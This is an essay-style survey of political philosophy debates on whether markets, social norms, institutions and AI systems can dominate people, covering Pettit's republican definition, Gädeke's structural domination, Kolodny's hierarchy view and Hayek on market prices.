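# Can AI systems, markets and other impersonal structures dominate people?

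## What domination is and why it is thought to need a dominator

In political philosophy, someone is dominated when they live under a power that another can use over them at will. The word "domination" comes from the Latin *dominus*, meaning master, and philosophers still treat a slave's subjection to a master as the clearest case, followed by a tyrant's power over subjects and a husband's power over his wife in patriarchal societies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), theorists broadly agree that domination is a social power, that it typically goes with an imbalance between the parties, and that it is unjust and in some sense unconstrained, but they agree on much less beyond that.

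Much of the recent work comes from neo-republicanism, the school of Philip Pettit, Quentin Skinner and Frank Lovett, which defines freedom as the absence of domination. Its founders were arguing against Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century historian of ideas, who held that people are free to the extent that others do not interfere with them. Neo-republicans reply that non-interference is not enough if somebody has the power to interfere at will.

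Familiar examples of dominators, such as masters, tyrants and husbands, are people. But people also complain of domination by markets, bureaucracies and customs, and lately by the software that sets warehouse workers' tasks and cuts their hours. Philosophers disagree about whether such complaints can be literally true, because they disagree about whether a dominator must be an agent, meaning something that forms representations of the world, has goals, and acts on those representations to achieve its goals. All sides accept that only an agent can be dominated.

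### Pettit's definition

Most of the dispute takes its terms from a definition in Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism*, which the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke quotes and examines in *Does a Mugger Dominate* (2020). On this definition, one party has dominating power over another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make.

In Pettit's usage, interference means removing one of the options a person has in a choice, replacing it with a different one, or misrepresenting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates these with a bicycle. A driver who crushes it removes the owner's option of riding it. A vandal who slashes a tyre replaces that option with a worse one, riding after a repair. A bully who convinces a credulous owner that only idiots ride bicycles misrepresents the option. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*,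 a draft for a seminar at New York University, also counts credible threats to do any of these things. An offer is not interference because, as Pettit (2024) points out in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, a reward that a person can turn down leaves all the old options in place and adds one more.

The definition requires only a capacity to interfere. The standard example is a kindly slave-owner who likes his slave and never gives him orders or punishes him. The slave is free by Berlin's measure, because nobody interferes with him, but not by Pettit's, because everything he does depends on the owner's permission, which the owner can withdraw.

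Pettit makes the same point with an image from Berlin, who compared options to doors and held that a choice is free only if every door is open, including those the chooser does not want to go through. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can shut a door at will. If there is one, anyone who goes through does so because the doorkeeper lets them.

The capacity to interfere that domination requires must be more or less ready for use. A robber who left his gun at home has at most a potential power over the people he meets in the park. Pettit now draws the line by distinguishing "possible for" from "possible that". Domination exists when it is possible for an actual agent to interfere, depending on what that agent wants. It does not exist merely because it is possible that such an agent will appear, or that someone already present will acquire the means to interfere. Either prospect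 warrants concern in proportion to its likelihood. But someone already under an agent's power has a further complaint, which does not weaken as interference becomes less likely.

Critics object that the capacity clause counts far too many people as dominators. A carer could push someone in her care down the stairs, and a strong man could beat up most of his neighbours. If the ability to interfere is enough, both are dominators, even though neither would ever do it. The feminist philosopher Marilyn Friedman therefore proposed counting only actual or attempted interference. One problem with her proposal is that a wife who keeps out of trouble by flattering her husband and avoiding him would no longer count as dominated. A better reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out, is to read "can interfere" as "can interfere without penalty". On this reading, a carer whom the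 law would punish has lost much of the relevant power, even though she is still physically able to do harm.

That reply already depends on the second clause. Power is "arbitrary" in this sense when nothing outside its holder's will effectively controls it, so it need not be capricious or wicked, and the holder may use it wisely for a lifetime. Pettit warns against confusing an arbitrary power of interference with a power of arbitrary interference. The first phrase describes a lack of checks, while the second invites a judgement about whether the interference would be justified. He thinks readers who confuse the two wrongly conclude that the definition includes a moral verdict.

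*Up Close and Personal*, a conference paper on domination at work, gives the general formula of Pettit's later writings, that A dominates B when A has a power to interfere in B's choices and B cannot effectively control how A uses it. Whether a judge who can send people to prison dominates them therefore depends on whether that power is effectively controlled. The control has to come from outside the person who holds the power. An owner's good character does not reduce his power, and neither does his promise to use it gently, since he could break the promise. Pettit accepts an inner restraint only if it makes the holder unable to interfere, as a deep-seated neurosis might.

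The third clause limits domination to choices that a person is otherwise able to make. On Pettit's view, someone too ill to leave bed is neither free nor unfree in the choice of whether to climb a mountain. Domination in any choice is bad to some degree, but Pettit considers it serious only when the power is over what he calls the basic liberties, the choices that people need in order to flourish in their particular society. His examples include speaking, associating, moving house and gaining access to material resources. People have enough protection in these choices when they can look one another in the eye, with no good reason to be fearful or deferential because of anyone's power to interfere. The test allows for degrees, and for powers too trivial to need removing.

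### Why the dominator has to be an agent

Pettit's definition of domination includes somebody who dominates, and Lovett says more bluntly that "to be dominated is to have a master". The agent condition is the claim that only an agent, single or collective, can dominate. Neo-republicans have reasons for this condition.

One reason is that domination gives its victims a complaint against other people. A slave has such a complaint, but victims of a storm or a disease suffer a misfortune and have nobody to resent. An illness dominates someone's life only as a figure of speech. This argument works well for weather and disease, but it does not establish the agent condition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, institutions, laws and norms are shaped by human activity and could have been otherwise. A person might therefore have a complaint against a social arrangement, and so in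 a sense against other people, without being able to point to any particular dominator.

The view that domination needs a dominator relies more on the idea of a will. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that any external obstacle that blocks what a person wants to do takes away their freedom, whether it is a guard or a landslide across the road. Berlin counted only constraints that other agents impose, though Pettit thinks he merely stipulated this. Pettit's own reason is that a choice is properly unfree only when another agent controls it, which means being able to hinder it at will. A landslide reduces what travellers can do, and a decent society will clear the road, but it doesn't give anyone control over where they go. A guard has that control even if he lets everyone through, because he could stop them at will.

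The same thought explains why a dominator must have a real choice about whether to interfere. *Up Close and Personal* gives the example of a man whom a kidnapper forces at gunpoint to act as a jailer. Although the man locks the prisoner in, he dominates no one, because he and the prisoner are both subject to the kidnapper's will.

None of this will persuade a reader who already believes that structures dominate, because the principle that only another agent's control makes a choice unfree is close to what that reader denies. In its favor, the principle neatly explains the cases of the slave and the doorkeeper, which Berlin's and Hobbes's theories do not.

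The holder must also know of the power. Gädeke illustrates this condition with a visitor to a park who is unknowingly carrying a gun in his bag. He has the means to shoot anybody in range, but he cannot decide to use a weapon he does not know about, so on Pettit's account he dominates nobody until he finds it. The same is true of an armed man who has not yet noticed a walker at the far end of the park. Pettit restates the condition in the 2026 draft, where he says that someone unaware of their resources has a material power of interfering but not a power of interference. The person subject to the power does not need to know of it. If someone discovered years later that a stranger could have ruined them at any moment, Pettit would say that they had lacked full freedom all that time.

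The awareness condition makes one person's freedom depend on what another has noticed, which may seem odd, but it protects the theory against a serious objection. For almost anyone, there is some crowd that could stop them from doing almost anything if all its members joined in. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who would rather object to relations of inferiority between persons, concludes that on the republican view domination is everywhere and inescapable. Theorists call this the problem of "cheap domination", since a complaint that applies to everyone all the time is not worth making. Pettit answers that a crowd whose members have not combined, and do not know that the others would back them, is not yet an agent with power over anybody. He contrasts it with a café full of hostile racists who each know that the rest would support them in ordering a newcomer out, and who therefore dominate the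 newcomer before anyone has spoken.

How much a dominator needs to know is less clear. A slave-owner knows exactly whom his orders will affect. The owners of a large corporation may know their workers only as numbers on a page, but Pettit still wants to count them as dominators. *Up Close and Personal* concedes that the knowledge requirement is hard to specify. This vagueness matters little for masters and bosses, but it is a bigger problem for companies and AI systems, where it is already uncertain what would count as knowing.

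Pettit allows for agents other than human beings. In the 2026 draft, he counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about a goal across some range of changing circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. His examples are a local council, which works out new plans as situations arise, and a team of lifeguards, who have a ready plan for each of a few emergencies. The criterion does not require a body or consciousness.

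### The argument against impersonal domination

Together these commitments yield a short argument.

1. Domination is subjection to another's will.
2. Markets, norms, offices and machines have no will.
3. So markets, norms, offices and machines cannot dominate.

Anyone who accepts the two premises has to accept the conclusion, but the conclusion is compatible with the view that a market can ruin people and a rule can be unjust. It means only that the ruin or injustice is not domination. The dispute is partly about a word, but it also matters because the diagnosis affects the remedy. People can try to check a person who holds power, or take the power away. When no one holds it, they have to change the arrangement itself, and it may not be obvious who could do that or whom to hold responsible in the meantime.

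Some philosophers deny the first premise and treat living under another's will as one form of domination among others. Gädeke argues that social norms can disempower people over and above their relation to any particular dominator, and some readers of Marx say something similar about market forces. Pettit has conceded that sexist norms, or arrangements that give employers an advantage in bargaining, exercise "a sort of structural domination", but only insofar as they more or less ensure that some agents will dominate others. He denies that they dominate in their own right. If every impersonal constraint that people had failed to control dominated them, he argues, they ought to regulate changes in their language as the Académie française does, which he finds quite implausible. The example counts against the broadest version of the rival view, but Pettit admits that his opponents do not clearly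 hold that version. Changes in language are also a poor comparison for a labour market on which people's livelihoods depend.

Others deny the second premise, at least for some items on the list. The person who holds an office has a will, even if the office itself does not. A company or a state may be an agent, with judgements and goals that are not simply those of its members. An AI system that pursues goals over many steps without a person approving each decision is at least a candidate for agency. This answer keeps the condition that only agents can dominate, but counts more things as agents. It is hard to see how it could help anyone who thinks that prices dominate people.

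One can also accept the conclusion and explain the wrong differently. What looks like domination by a structure may be domination by the people it empowers. The philosopher Rafeeq Hasan has named this the facilitation view, and *Up Close and Personal* defends it for employment. Because a few people own most productive assets, nearly everyone else must sign contracts that put them under a boss. Anyone who objects to the boss's power therefore has enough reason to attack the pattern of ownership that causes it, without counting that pattern as a second kind of dominator. Or the wrong may be something other than domination, such as poverty, unfairness, or the inferiority that concerns Kolodny.

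### A town short of water

An invented case helps distinguish the candidates. A town of a thousand households draws its water from one reservoir, which in a dry summer holds enough for nine hundred. In each of five dry summers, the town tries a different way of deciding which households go without water.

In the first summer, an official decides household by household who gets water, and nobody can review her decisions. In the second, the town sells the water, and the price settles above what a hundred households can afford. In the third, the town follows an old rule that the valves on the highest ground close first, and the clerk who closes them has no say. In the fourth, a company owns the waterworks and chooses whom to supply. In the fifth, the council has told an AI system to make the water last, and each day the system works out which valves to shut and shuts them without any person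 approving the choice. By coincidence, the same hundred households lose their water on the same days every summer and suffer the same hardship.

People fare equally well in all five summers, but Pettit's definition separates them. In the official's summer, the official is plainly a dominator. Her power extends well beyond the households with dry taps, because the other nine hundred have water only with her permission. Everyone in town therefore has reason to stay on her good side. In the summer of the price, people have reason to save or work longer hours, but flattering someone wouldn't help them. That difference is very important to neo-republicans, though it may matter less to a family carrying water from the next valley.

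The other summers are harder to classify, and so is the price. If one rich household can buy enough water to determine what the rest pay, that household holds power in the market. People write rules, and if the mayor could suspend the old rule for anyone she liked, the town would depend on her, whatever the clerk did. With the company, it is uncertain whether the town is subject to the will of the firm or of its directors. With the AI system, it is uncertain whether the system can hold power that it can use at will, and whether the council is the real holder if it can still override the system or switch it off.

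Suppose that no buyer is large enough to move the price, nobody can suspend the rule, and the council can no longer override the AI system. A hundred households still have no water, because of arrangements that people made and could have made differently. If the three-step argument is sound, neither the price nor the rule dominates them, and the AI system doesn't either if it has no will. A defender of the agent condition can count this in favour of replacing the official. A critic can reply that the households are, if anything, worse off than they were under the official, because they could at least argue with her.

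## Structural domination: norms and social positions

A mugger points a gun at someone walking through a park and demands their valuables. Pettit counts this as domination because the walker can hand over the wallet, run or plead only if the mugger lets them. Gädeke thinks the case shows that Pettit's definition is flawed. Her attempt to repair it leads her to conclude that social norms can dominate a person even when there is no dominator.

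### The mugger in the park

It is hard to say whom the mugger dominates. Pettit's definition requires only a capacity to interfere, so the mugger dominates everyone he could shoot, whether or not he has drawn his gun. That includes a man lying on the grass who has not noticed him, and Gädeke finds this far too indiscriminate. If the mugger instead dominates only the person he threatens, then domination begins with an act of interference, and Pettit's theory loses what distinguished it from Berlin's. A kindly slave-owner who never threatens anybody would no longer count as dominating his slaves.

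Pettit requires that the mugger know of his power, which limits the victims to people he has noticed. This doesn't explain why the man on the grass, once noticed, should be in the same position as someone with a gun to their head. Several critics have settled for a theory of interference. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, for instance, holds that the prospect of interference is what matters, and that talk of capacities is only a way to estimate its probability.

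Gädeke looks for a solution in the standard cases of domination. A slave may be stronger and cleverer than his master, but the master still has power over him because the law makes the slave his property and will enforce his claim. Informal norms can have the same effect. She imagines a society where people regard sexual harassment as part of flirting and treat a woman's "no" as a move in the game. Rape may be illegal there, but when a woman presses charges, people tell her that she provoked the man by rejecting him.

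Gädeke reserves the word "domination" for robust capacities that social norms and practices give to people in certain positions. In a society of equals, a rapist might find a woman alone, with nobody near enough to stop him. Gädeke calls his capacity to attack her opportunistic, because it vanishes as soon as a passer-by turns up. In a sexist society his capacity is robust, because the courts will almost certainly not convict him even if someone calls the police. A husband in that society dominates his wife whether he enjoys his privileges or resents them.

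Whether the mugger dominates anyone therefore depends on the society around the park. If people there tolerate the mugging of women, he dominates every woman he has noticed, including those he leaves alone. He doesn't dominate any of the men, because the authorities would punish him for robbing a man. If the society has no such norms, he is an ordinary criminal who endangers everyone in the park but dominates no one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a variation that supports her case. A man who has just escaped from slavery in the American South robs an elderly slave-owner. For a few minutes he can do as he likes with his victim, but it would be strange to say that he is the one who dominates.

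Gädeke holds that a person with a gun to their head might not be dominated, which many readers will still find hard to accept. She agrees that the mugger takes away some of the victim's freedom of choice, but argues that in a society of equals he cannot take away the victim's status as a free person, which the authorities uphold by prosecuting the mugger.

That answer is less convincing when the crime lasts longer. A kidnapper might keep someone in a cellar for ten years, in a country whose police would arrest him within the hour if they knew. The prisoner lives entirely at his will. Gädeke calls long kidnappings a limiting case and says we must ask why the neighbours noticed nothing and the police failed to respond. Sometimes a social norm will explain this, but if the cellar was just well hidden, Pettit's definition seems right about the case and hers wrong. Blunt (2015), in *On the Source,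 Site, and Modes of Domination*, makes a related point against theorists who find domination only where officially recognised institutions support it. Their view excludes people whom traffickers hold in illegal debt bondage, whose lives differ from a slave's only in lacking legal recognition. Gädeke can include many of these people, because informal norms count on her account, but perhaps not all of them.

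Pettit might try to reach Gädeke's verdicts more simply. He already says that a dominator can interfere with little to deter him, and what deters a mugger depends on law and custom. Gädeke asks why the deterrent has to come from society, since a victim's pepper spray also deters mugging. If a passing advantage is enough to make the mugger a dominator, then he ought to stop being one whenever his victim has a passing means of retaliation. Yet in the sexist society, a woman's word still counts for less than a man's even if she carries a gun.

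### Peripheral agents and systemic domination

A robust power depends on other people. The men in the sexist society could not count on impunity unless police officers, jurors and neighbours went on treating accusations of rape as they do. Gädeke, borrowing a term from the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg, calls such people peripheral agents. They do not themselves dominate the woman, because none of them has a robust capacity to interfere with her, but they keep up the practices that give other men that capacity. Some of them are women. Interpersonal domination, her name for the kind in which a particular person holds the power, thus involves at least three parties where Pettit describes two. (She is concerned with relations between human beings, and sets aside deities and aliens who might need nobody's support.)

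Now suppose that the woman has no man in her life. She works on a helpdesk for women, lives in a women's housing project and avoids relationships with men. Pettit would say that she risks domination but does not yet suffer it, since no man has a capacity to interfere with her that is ready for use. Gädeke disagrees, because other people decide what the woman's sexuality means and she has no say in it. Advertisers use women's bodies to sell cars, film-makers celebrate submissive women, and men in the street comment on her looks. Gädeke calls this systemic domination, the disempowerment that people suffer under social norms even when they face no particular dominator. Women in the park whom the mugger has not seen suffer it too. A woman who hides from him behind a tree escapes his power over her but is still subject to the norms that would let him get away with robbing her.

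The woman could reasonably resent the advertisements and the remarks without seeing them as signs that a husband will one day have power over her. If Pettit is right that she faces only a risk, her complaint should shrink as the risk does, and almost disappear if she arranges her life so that no man is ever likely to have that power. On this point, Gädeke describes her situation better than Pettit does, whether or not "domination" is the right word for it.

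Systemic domination does not include every norm that people cannot control. Pettit had objected that critics of impersonal power ought to worry about changes in their language. Gädeke replies that language does not usually empower some speakers at the expense of others, and that everyone who speaks it helps to change it. She also does not count men in the sexist society as dominated, because its norms favour them, even though they did not choose those norms. Likewise, in the town whose old rule closes the highest valves first, the families on the hill cannot claim systemic domination merely because a rule they did not choose has cut off their water. They could if the rule were one of many practices that left people from the hill without a voice in the town.

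### Institutions and well-meaning people

Gädeke holds that a slave-owner still dominates, although he owes his power to an institution. Hasan, in *Republicanism and Structural Domination* (2021), goes further and argues that the institution of slavery dominates the slave and that labour law dominates the worker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that individuals as such never dominate anyone. One of his reasons is that if social conditions merely helped individuals to dominate, a slave-owner would not differ in essence from a bandit in an alley. Both can force people to do things, the slave-owner with the support of law and custom and the bandit with a pistol. Hasan also considers people who have no master but live where they could be enslaved at any time, and it is hard to regard them as free.

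This second case is a stronger objection to Pettit than the woman without a man, because these people clearly have more to complain of than an injury to their standing. But Hasan's conclusion has a serious drawback. If only the institution dominates, the owner becomes something like its local representative. Yet slaves had to study their owners' moods, and that dependence on a particular person's will was what made "domination" seem the right word for slavery in the first place.

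People who mean no harm can pass on some of these norms. The political theorist Sharon Krause recalls that her mother insisted she replace her natural stride with smaller, more "ladylike" steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that patriarchal ideology may dominate both mother and daughter here. It compares their case to one described by the Czech dissident Václav Havel, in which a greengrocer displays a slogan favourable to the communist regime in his shop window. In Blunt's account, the grocer knows that he would lose his job if he refused, and by complying he helps to keep the system going.

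The grocer knows what he is being made to do and would rather not do it, whereas a daughter who has learned her lesson well takes small steps without thinking and may find them graceful. Fusco and Hickson's *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, a conference paper with the same title as Hasan's article, defends the idea that structures dominate but limits it to constraints that are imposed from outside and that people typically recognise as alien. On this account, the grocer is dominated but the contented daughter is not. Her case differs from one Pettit allows, in which someone lives under another person's power for years without knowing it, so excluding hers need not be arbitrary. The secret master has a will distinct from his victim's, but once a person has fully adopted a norm, it is much harder to say which part of her conduct comes from the norm and which part from her.

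How much blame the mother deserves is a separate question. *Who Should Fight Domination?* distinguishes moral responsibility for what people do within a structure of domination from political responsibility for the structure. Dominators, the dominated and peripheral agents all share political responsibility. Peripheral agents ought to acknowledge and undermine their positions, even if they have done nothing cruel.

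### The case for the facilitation view

Those who hold the facilitation view can accept nearly all of this social description. Pettit agrees that marriage law and workplace law are usually what give husbands and employers their power. Such structures, in words Gädeke quotes, "facilitate the worst forms of invasion and domination in a society". He denies only that the structures themselves also dominate. Blunt distinguishes the source of domination from its site. The source is where the power comes from, which may be a person's own strength or a social institution. The site is where the power operates, either in dealings between agents or in the system of rules itself. On the facilitation view, institutions are often a source of domination, but the site is always dealings between agents.

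Lovett defends this with an example that Blunt reports. Slavery is legal on a certain island. One night all the slave-owners realise that it is wrong to own people, and they sail away for good. Slavery remains legal, but nobody is left who could interfere with the people the law classes as slaves, so it makes little sense to say that they are still dominated. Lovett also considers the reverse case, in which the state abolishes slavery but a former owner is strong enough to keep her slaves under control, so little changes for them. It seems, then, that domination requires people who dominate, but can continue after the institution is abolished.

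Lovett's island is a weaker objection to Gädeke than it seems. She holds that a system has no power beyond that of the people who act within it, and that systemic domination arises from the daily conduct of peripheral agents. The island has apparently lost the people who would apply the law as well as those who profited from it, so Gädeke could agree that the remaining islanders are free. A harder test would be an island where the owners have left but magistrates and neighbours remain, ready to hand any unclaimed slave to the next person who asks. Pettit and Lovett would have to say that the islanders in this case are free until someone asks for them.

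Republicans who reject the idea of structural domination can still criticise the source of arbitrary power. Fusco and Hickson deny this, arguing that such republicans can only insulate people from that power. But someone who objects to husbands' power over their wives has good reason to change the law of marriage, and Pettit wants to restructure social relations, as Gädeke acknowledges. Accepting or rejecting structural domination leads to different recommendations only when a structure harms people without putting them under anyone's power.

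Blunt argues that a legal system can dominate people even when the officials who apply it do not. Lovett holds that power is not arbitrary if publicly known and impartially enforced rules constrain it, whoever makes the rules. To test this view, Blunt imagines an ideal form of apartheid, in which a white minority writes discriminatory laws and independent judges apply them strictly, including against white people who break them. Nobody in the black majority depends on an official's whims. Lovett accepts that this would not be domination, though it might be unfair. Blunt thinks it would obviously be domination. A university administrator who turns away an applicant because the law excludes her group has no discretion, and so does not dominate her. But the law limits the applicant's choices and she has no power to contest it, so Blunt concludes that the site of domination is the system.

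Blunt's account still has dominators, however, namely the agents who used arbitrary power to shape the rules. He can therefore keep the premise that domination is subjection to another's will, provided that the will may belong to a legislator the victim never meets. He gives up that premise only in a more fanciful case, in which an outside legislator lays down the apartheid laws and dies, and automatons that nobody can reprogram enforce them. The privileged group cannot change the laws either, and the machines have no will. Blunt says that this is at least possibly "pure" systemic domination, but too remote to be a pressing concern. Counting it as domination also conflicts with the definition at the end of his article, which still requires an agent with the capacity to interfere.

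### When a crowd dominates

Those who hold that only agents can dominate must say which groups of people count as agents. Otherwise, any crowd that could gang up on someone would dominate them. The political scientist Keith Dowding calls this the coalition problem. Pettit and Christian List answered it by requiring a group agent, an organised body with its own judgements and goals. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the students in a lecture hall could prevent the professor from teaching, but they are only a collection of individuals. It would be different if they had agreed to drive the professor off campus after one more surprise quiz.

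Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that Pettit cannot consistently give this answer. Pettit says that a state does not dominate its citizens if they control it, and that their control ultimately depends on their readiness to resist, by revolution if necessary. But the citizens as a whole are not a group agent, because apart from the state's own representative bodies they have no way of deciding who speaks for them or of reconciling their opinions. Pettit must therefore recognise powers that people hold together without forming a group agent. Simpson calls people who hold such a power a team. He borrows Pettit's example of holidaymakers on a beach who could save a drowning swimmer by forming a chain. Even before anyone has linked arms, it is true that they can save him.

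Simpson describes a slave with three masters to show that teams can dominate. Any two of the masters could overpower the slave together. At first, one wants to attack and the other two refuse. The slave is plainly dominated, but oddly by the two kind masters, because either of them could bring on the attack by a change of mind and the hostile master could not. Then the hostile master becomes kind as well. Now no single change of mind would lead to an attack, so we cannot identify a dominator by varying one person's will and holding the rest fixed. But the slave still has reason to ingratiate himself with his masters, and does what he likes only because they jointly permit it.

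Simpson's more realistic case is a Dalit, a member of the caste once called untouchable, who draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. Within living memory, people lynched Dalits for this. Suppose the villagers have all come to reject caste, and he draws his water without thinking of danger. Only their convictions keep them from attacking him, and Pettit denies that the good convictions of the powerful guarantee freedom. Simpson concludes that republicans face a dilemma. If a team's power can dominate, everyone is at the mercy of their neighbours. If it can't, the people have no power over the state, and the state dominates them all. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit describe the charge as an inconsistency between two demands: that the law robustly protect each individual, and that the people, working as a team, control the state that makes the law.

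Lovett has since proposed that a group can dominate if it is a "latent team". Its members have already solved the problem of coordinating with each other, or are about to, for reasons specific to their situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant hoping to use the toilet. The diners have made no plan, but each can expect the other diners and the staff to help throw him out. A student who charges the lectern can't expect others to help and will probably charge alone.

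This proposal greatly weakens Simpson's dilemma. The same citizens can be a latent team against a general who seizes power without being one against a neighbour, because they expect each other's help only against the general. And a villager who suddenly comes to hate Dalits cannot attack at will if he would first have to persuade everyone else. But a Dalit's safety still depends on what the villagers believe, as Simpson said. Simpson is content with that result. He thinks that freedom requires civic virtue, as older republicans taught, and that Pettit's theory cannot accommodate this view.

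Latent teams also bring the facilitation view closer to Gädeke's. The professor is safe and the homeless man is not because people have settled ideas about who belongs in a lecture hall and who belongs in a restaurant. To find out whether a crowd dominates someone, Lovett has to ask about that person's social status, which is where Gädeke begins. Lovett can still maintain that the norms create the team and the team dominates, but he can no longer identify the dominators before considering the social background.

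### Domination or social hierarchy

A 2025 journal symposium took up these questions in discussing Kolodny's book *The Pecking Order*, which argues that republicans find domination wherever anyone is exposed to an uncontrolled power. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, replies that this may be true of Pettit but is not true of Gädeke, who excludes merely opportunistic power. She adds that Gädeke's account, unlike Kolodny's theory of inferiority, can explain how a person may be low in a hierarchy without being below any identifiable individual, as an unemployed person is before she has an employer. Kolodny had written that one person cannot have greater power or authority over another if they do not interact. Icardi argues that people in this position are still dominated by others, because individuals keep the structure going, and when it disempowers one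 person it empowers another, whether or not the two ever meet.

Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, asks who the dominator is in that case. It can't be the people who keep up the norms, because Gädeke says that they do not dominate. Nor does it seem to be the people whom the norms favour, since many of them have no power to affect the woman. One might call them a dominant group, but that would not make them dominators. He concludes that Gädeke's account of domination is really an account of social hierarchy.

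Kolodny supports this by altering one of Gädeke's own examples, in which a cab driver leaves a person of colour at the kerb and stops for the white person next in the queue. In Kolodny's version, private drivers sometimes pick up hitchhikers but, out of prejudice, never stop for black ones. Declining to give someone a lift doesn't interfere with their choice, so Pettit's definition doesn't apply. White people still have an advantage, which Kolodny calls greater power "in comparison with" someone, as opposed to power over them. One person has it when they have more power over others in a group than another member has over those same others.

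This largely answers Icardi, because one person can have more power than another without the two ever dealing with each other. Kolodny notes that a person of low caste may have many superiors rather than one, because every member of the higher caste is individually their superior. He also claims to recognise hierarchies that Gädeke would miss. Suppose that the law punishes assaults on white people more severely, and with stronger condemnation, than assaults on black people, but that both penalties deter equally well. Nobody is less powerful as a result, but the law has ranked white people above black people. This example is difficult for Icardi, who doubted whether differences in regard could ground such a complaint without differences in power.

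Gädeke does suggest a possible dominator when she writes that the woman without a man depends on the "impersonal, accumulated will" of all those who reproduce the norms. If that were a will in the ordinary sense, she could keep the premise that domination is subjection to another's will and deny only that norms lack one. But nobody can exercise an accumulated will or hold it back, and that ability is what made the doorkeeper's will a threat to freedom. The diners in the restaurant could throw the homeless man out or let him stay, whereas the people who sustain a sexist culture cannot, as things are, decide together to do anything to this woman or to spare her.

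She does better to reject the first premise, as Hasan does, and most of what she says supports doing so. On this reading, domination is evil because it denies people equal standing, and living under a master's will is one way of being denied it. Pettit and Lovett accept both premises. Kolodny can accept the conclusion for norms, since he can explain what is wrong with them without using the word "domination". His own requirement is looser than Pettit and Lovett's, because he asks for some "person, group, or thing that dominates" but does not insist that it have a will.

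Gädeke's structures still differ from Kolodny's hierarchies. As Pettit reads him, Kolodny thinks one person is inferior to another only if the stronger party uses or endorses their power or the weaker one submits to it. A husband could then presumably end his wife's inferiority to him by renouncing his privileges, if she also refused to defer. Gädeke would say that he still dominates her, because the courts and the neighbours would still support him if he changed his mind. Here she is closer to Pettit than to Kolodny.

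Gädeke also has a reason to use "domination" for both the wife's situation and that of the woman who lives without men. The norms that disempower the single woman would also put her in a man's power if she married. Kolodny objects that the cab drivers' prejudice may not expose anyone to another's power of interference. He seems to be right about the cabs, and "hierarchy" is the better word for that case. But the connection does hold in the sexist society, and a woman who has stayed single to avoid being in a man's power would have reason to insist on "domination".

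## Market forces: Hayek's impersonal order and the Marxian critique

The norms in Gädeke's sexist society favour men over women, whereas a market price applies to everyone who buys or sells, and often nobody has decided what it should be. Friedrich Hayek, an economist who defended free markets, thought that people who live under such prices remain free for that reason. On one recent reading, Karl Marx described the same situation as a new kind of domination, to which even business owners are subject.

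### Hayek's argument

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek says that one person coerces another by controlling her circumstances so that she has to give up her own plan and serve his ends to avoid something worse. He counts people as free when nobody does this to them, however few options they have. A rock climber who sees only one way off a dangerous pitch hardly has a choice, but Hayek calls him free because he isn't serving anyone else's purpose.

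*Law, Legislation and Liberty*, published in three volumes in the 1970s, explains why prices do not coerce people in this sense. Hayek classes prices with languages and customs, as things that result from human action but not from human design. In an example from one of his earlier essays, tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers around the world use less of it, although nobody has ordered them to and most don't know why the price rose. Hayek concludes that market outcomes are neither just nor unjust, because nobody allots them. He admits that many would be very unjust if somebody had.

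*The Road to Serfdom* (1944) had already argued that millions of people need some way to coordinate their plans, and that if they refuse to submit to the impersonal forces of the market, they will have to submit to the power of other people. Hayek considers that power just as far beyond their control and therefore arbitrary. He adds that inequality is easier to bear, and hurts people's dignity less, when it comes from impersonal forces than when somebody has designed it.

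The three books together give this argument:

1. People are unfree only when someone makes them serve another person's will.
2. Competitive prices result from what many people do, but express no one's will.
3. So having to adjust to competitive prices does not make anyone unfree.
4. The only other way to run a complex economy is for some people to direct the rest.
5. So people who value freedom should submit to prices and not to directors.

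The first three steps closely resemble the argument that impersonal things cannot dominate because they have no will. *Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* (2019) notes that Hayek's idea of freedom is strikingly similar to Pettit's, although Pettit's politics are much further left. The fourth step is a factual premise about economies. Without it, Hayek has shown at most that prices leave people free, not that people should tolerate them.

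### The only spring in the oasis

Hayek thinks some prices are incompatible with freedom. In *The Constitution of Liberty*, he imagines settlers who came to an oasis expecting to buy water at a reasonable price. A second spring then dries up, and to survive they must do whatever the owner of the remaining one demands. Hayek calls this a clear case of coercion. He says a famous artist who will paint a portrait only for a very high fee coerces nobody, because people can do without a portrait. In his view, a monopolist can coerce people only if he sells something they need to stay alive or to keep what they value most.

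The owner of the spring did nothing to make the settlers dependent on him. Hayek therefore accepts that an accident can put people in someone's power, and that a person can coerce others by selling his own property. For such monopolies, Hayek suggests requiring the owner to charge everyone the same price. That would stop the owner from favouring one family and punishing another, but he could still charge them all nearly everything they had.

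Suppose instead that the oasis has twenty springs with twenty competing owners, and that a drought pushes the price just as high. The settlers suffer as much as before, but on Hayek's view nobody coerces them, because a settler who quarrels with one owner can buy from another at the same price. The settlers must pay or die in both cases, so what makes the original case coercive must be their dependence on one man's will.

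Pettit's theory also separates these cases, but under it the single owner dominates the settlers from the day the second spring dries up, even if he is generous and never raises his price. Hayek's definition of coercion seems to apply only once the owner starts making demands.

### Pettit's natural environment

Pettit largely agrees with Hayek about competitive markets. In "Freedom in the Market", he likens a properly functioning market to the natural environment. He argues that a system of property does not dominate people as long as it did not originate in domination and is the unintended result of their adjusting to one another. Like mountains and rainfall, it affects how much they can do with their freedom. People may still have good reason to complain about it, and a decent state may have good reason to respond.

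*Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* objects that Pettit's relaxed view of markets is inconsistent with his own theory. If the mere possibility of arbitrary interference makes people unfree, then markets put most people in the world in the position of slaves, because there is always someone whose business decisions could upend their lives. The article treats this as a reason to doubt the theory rather than to abolish markets.

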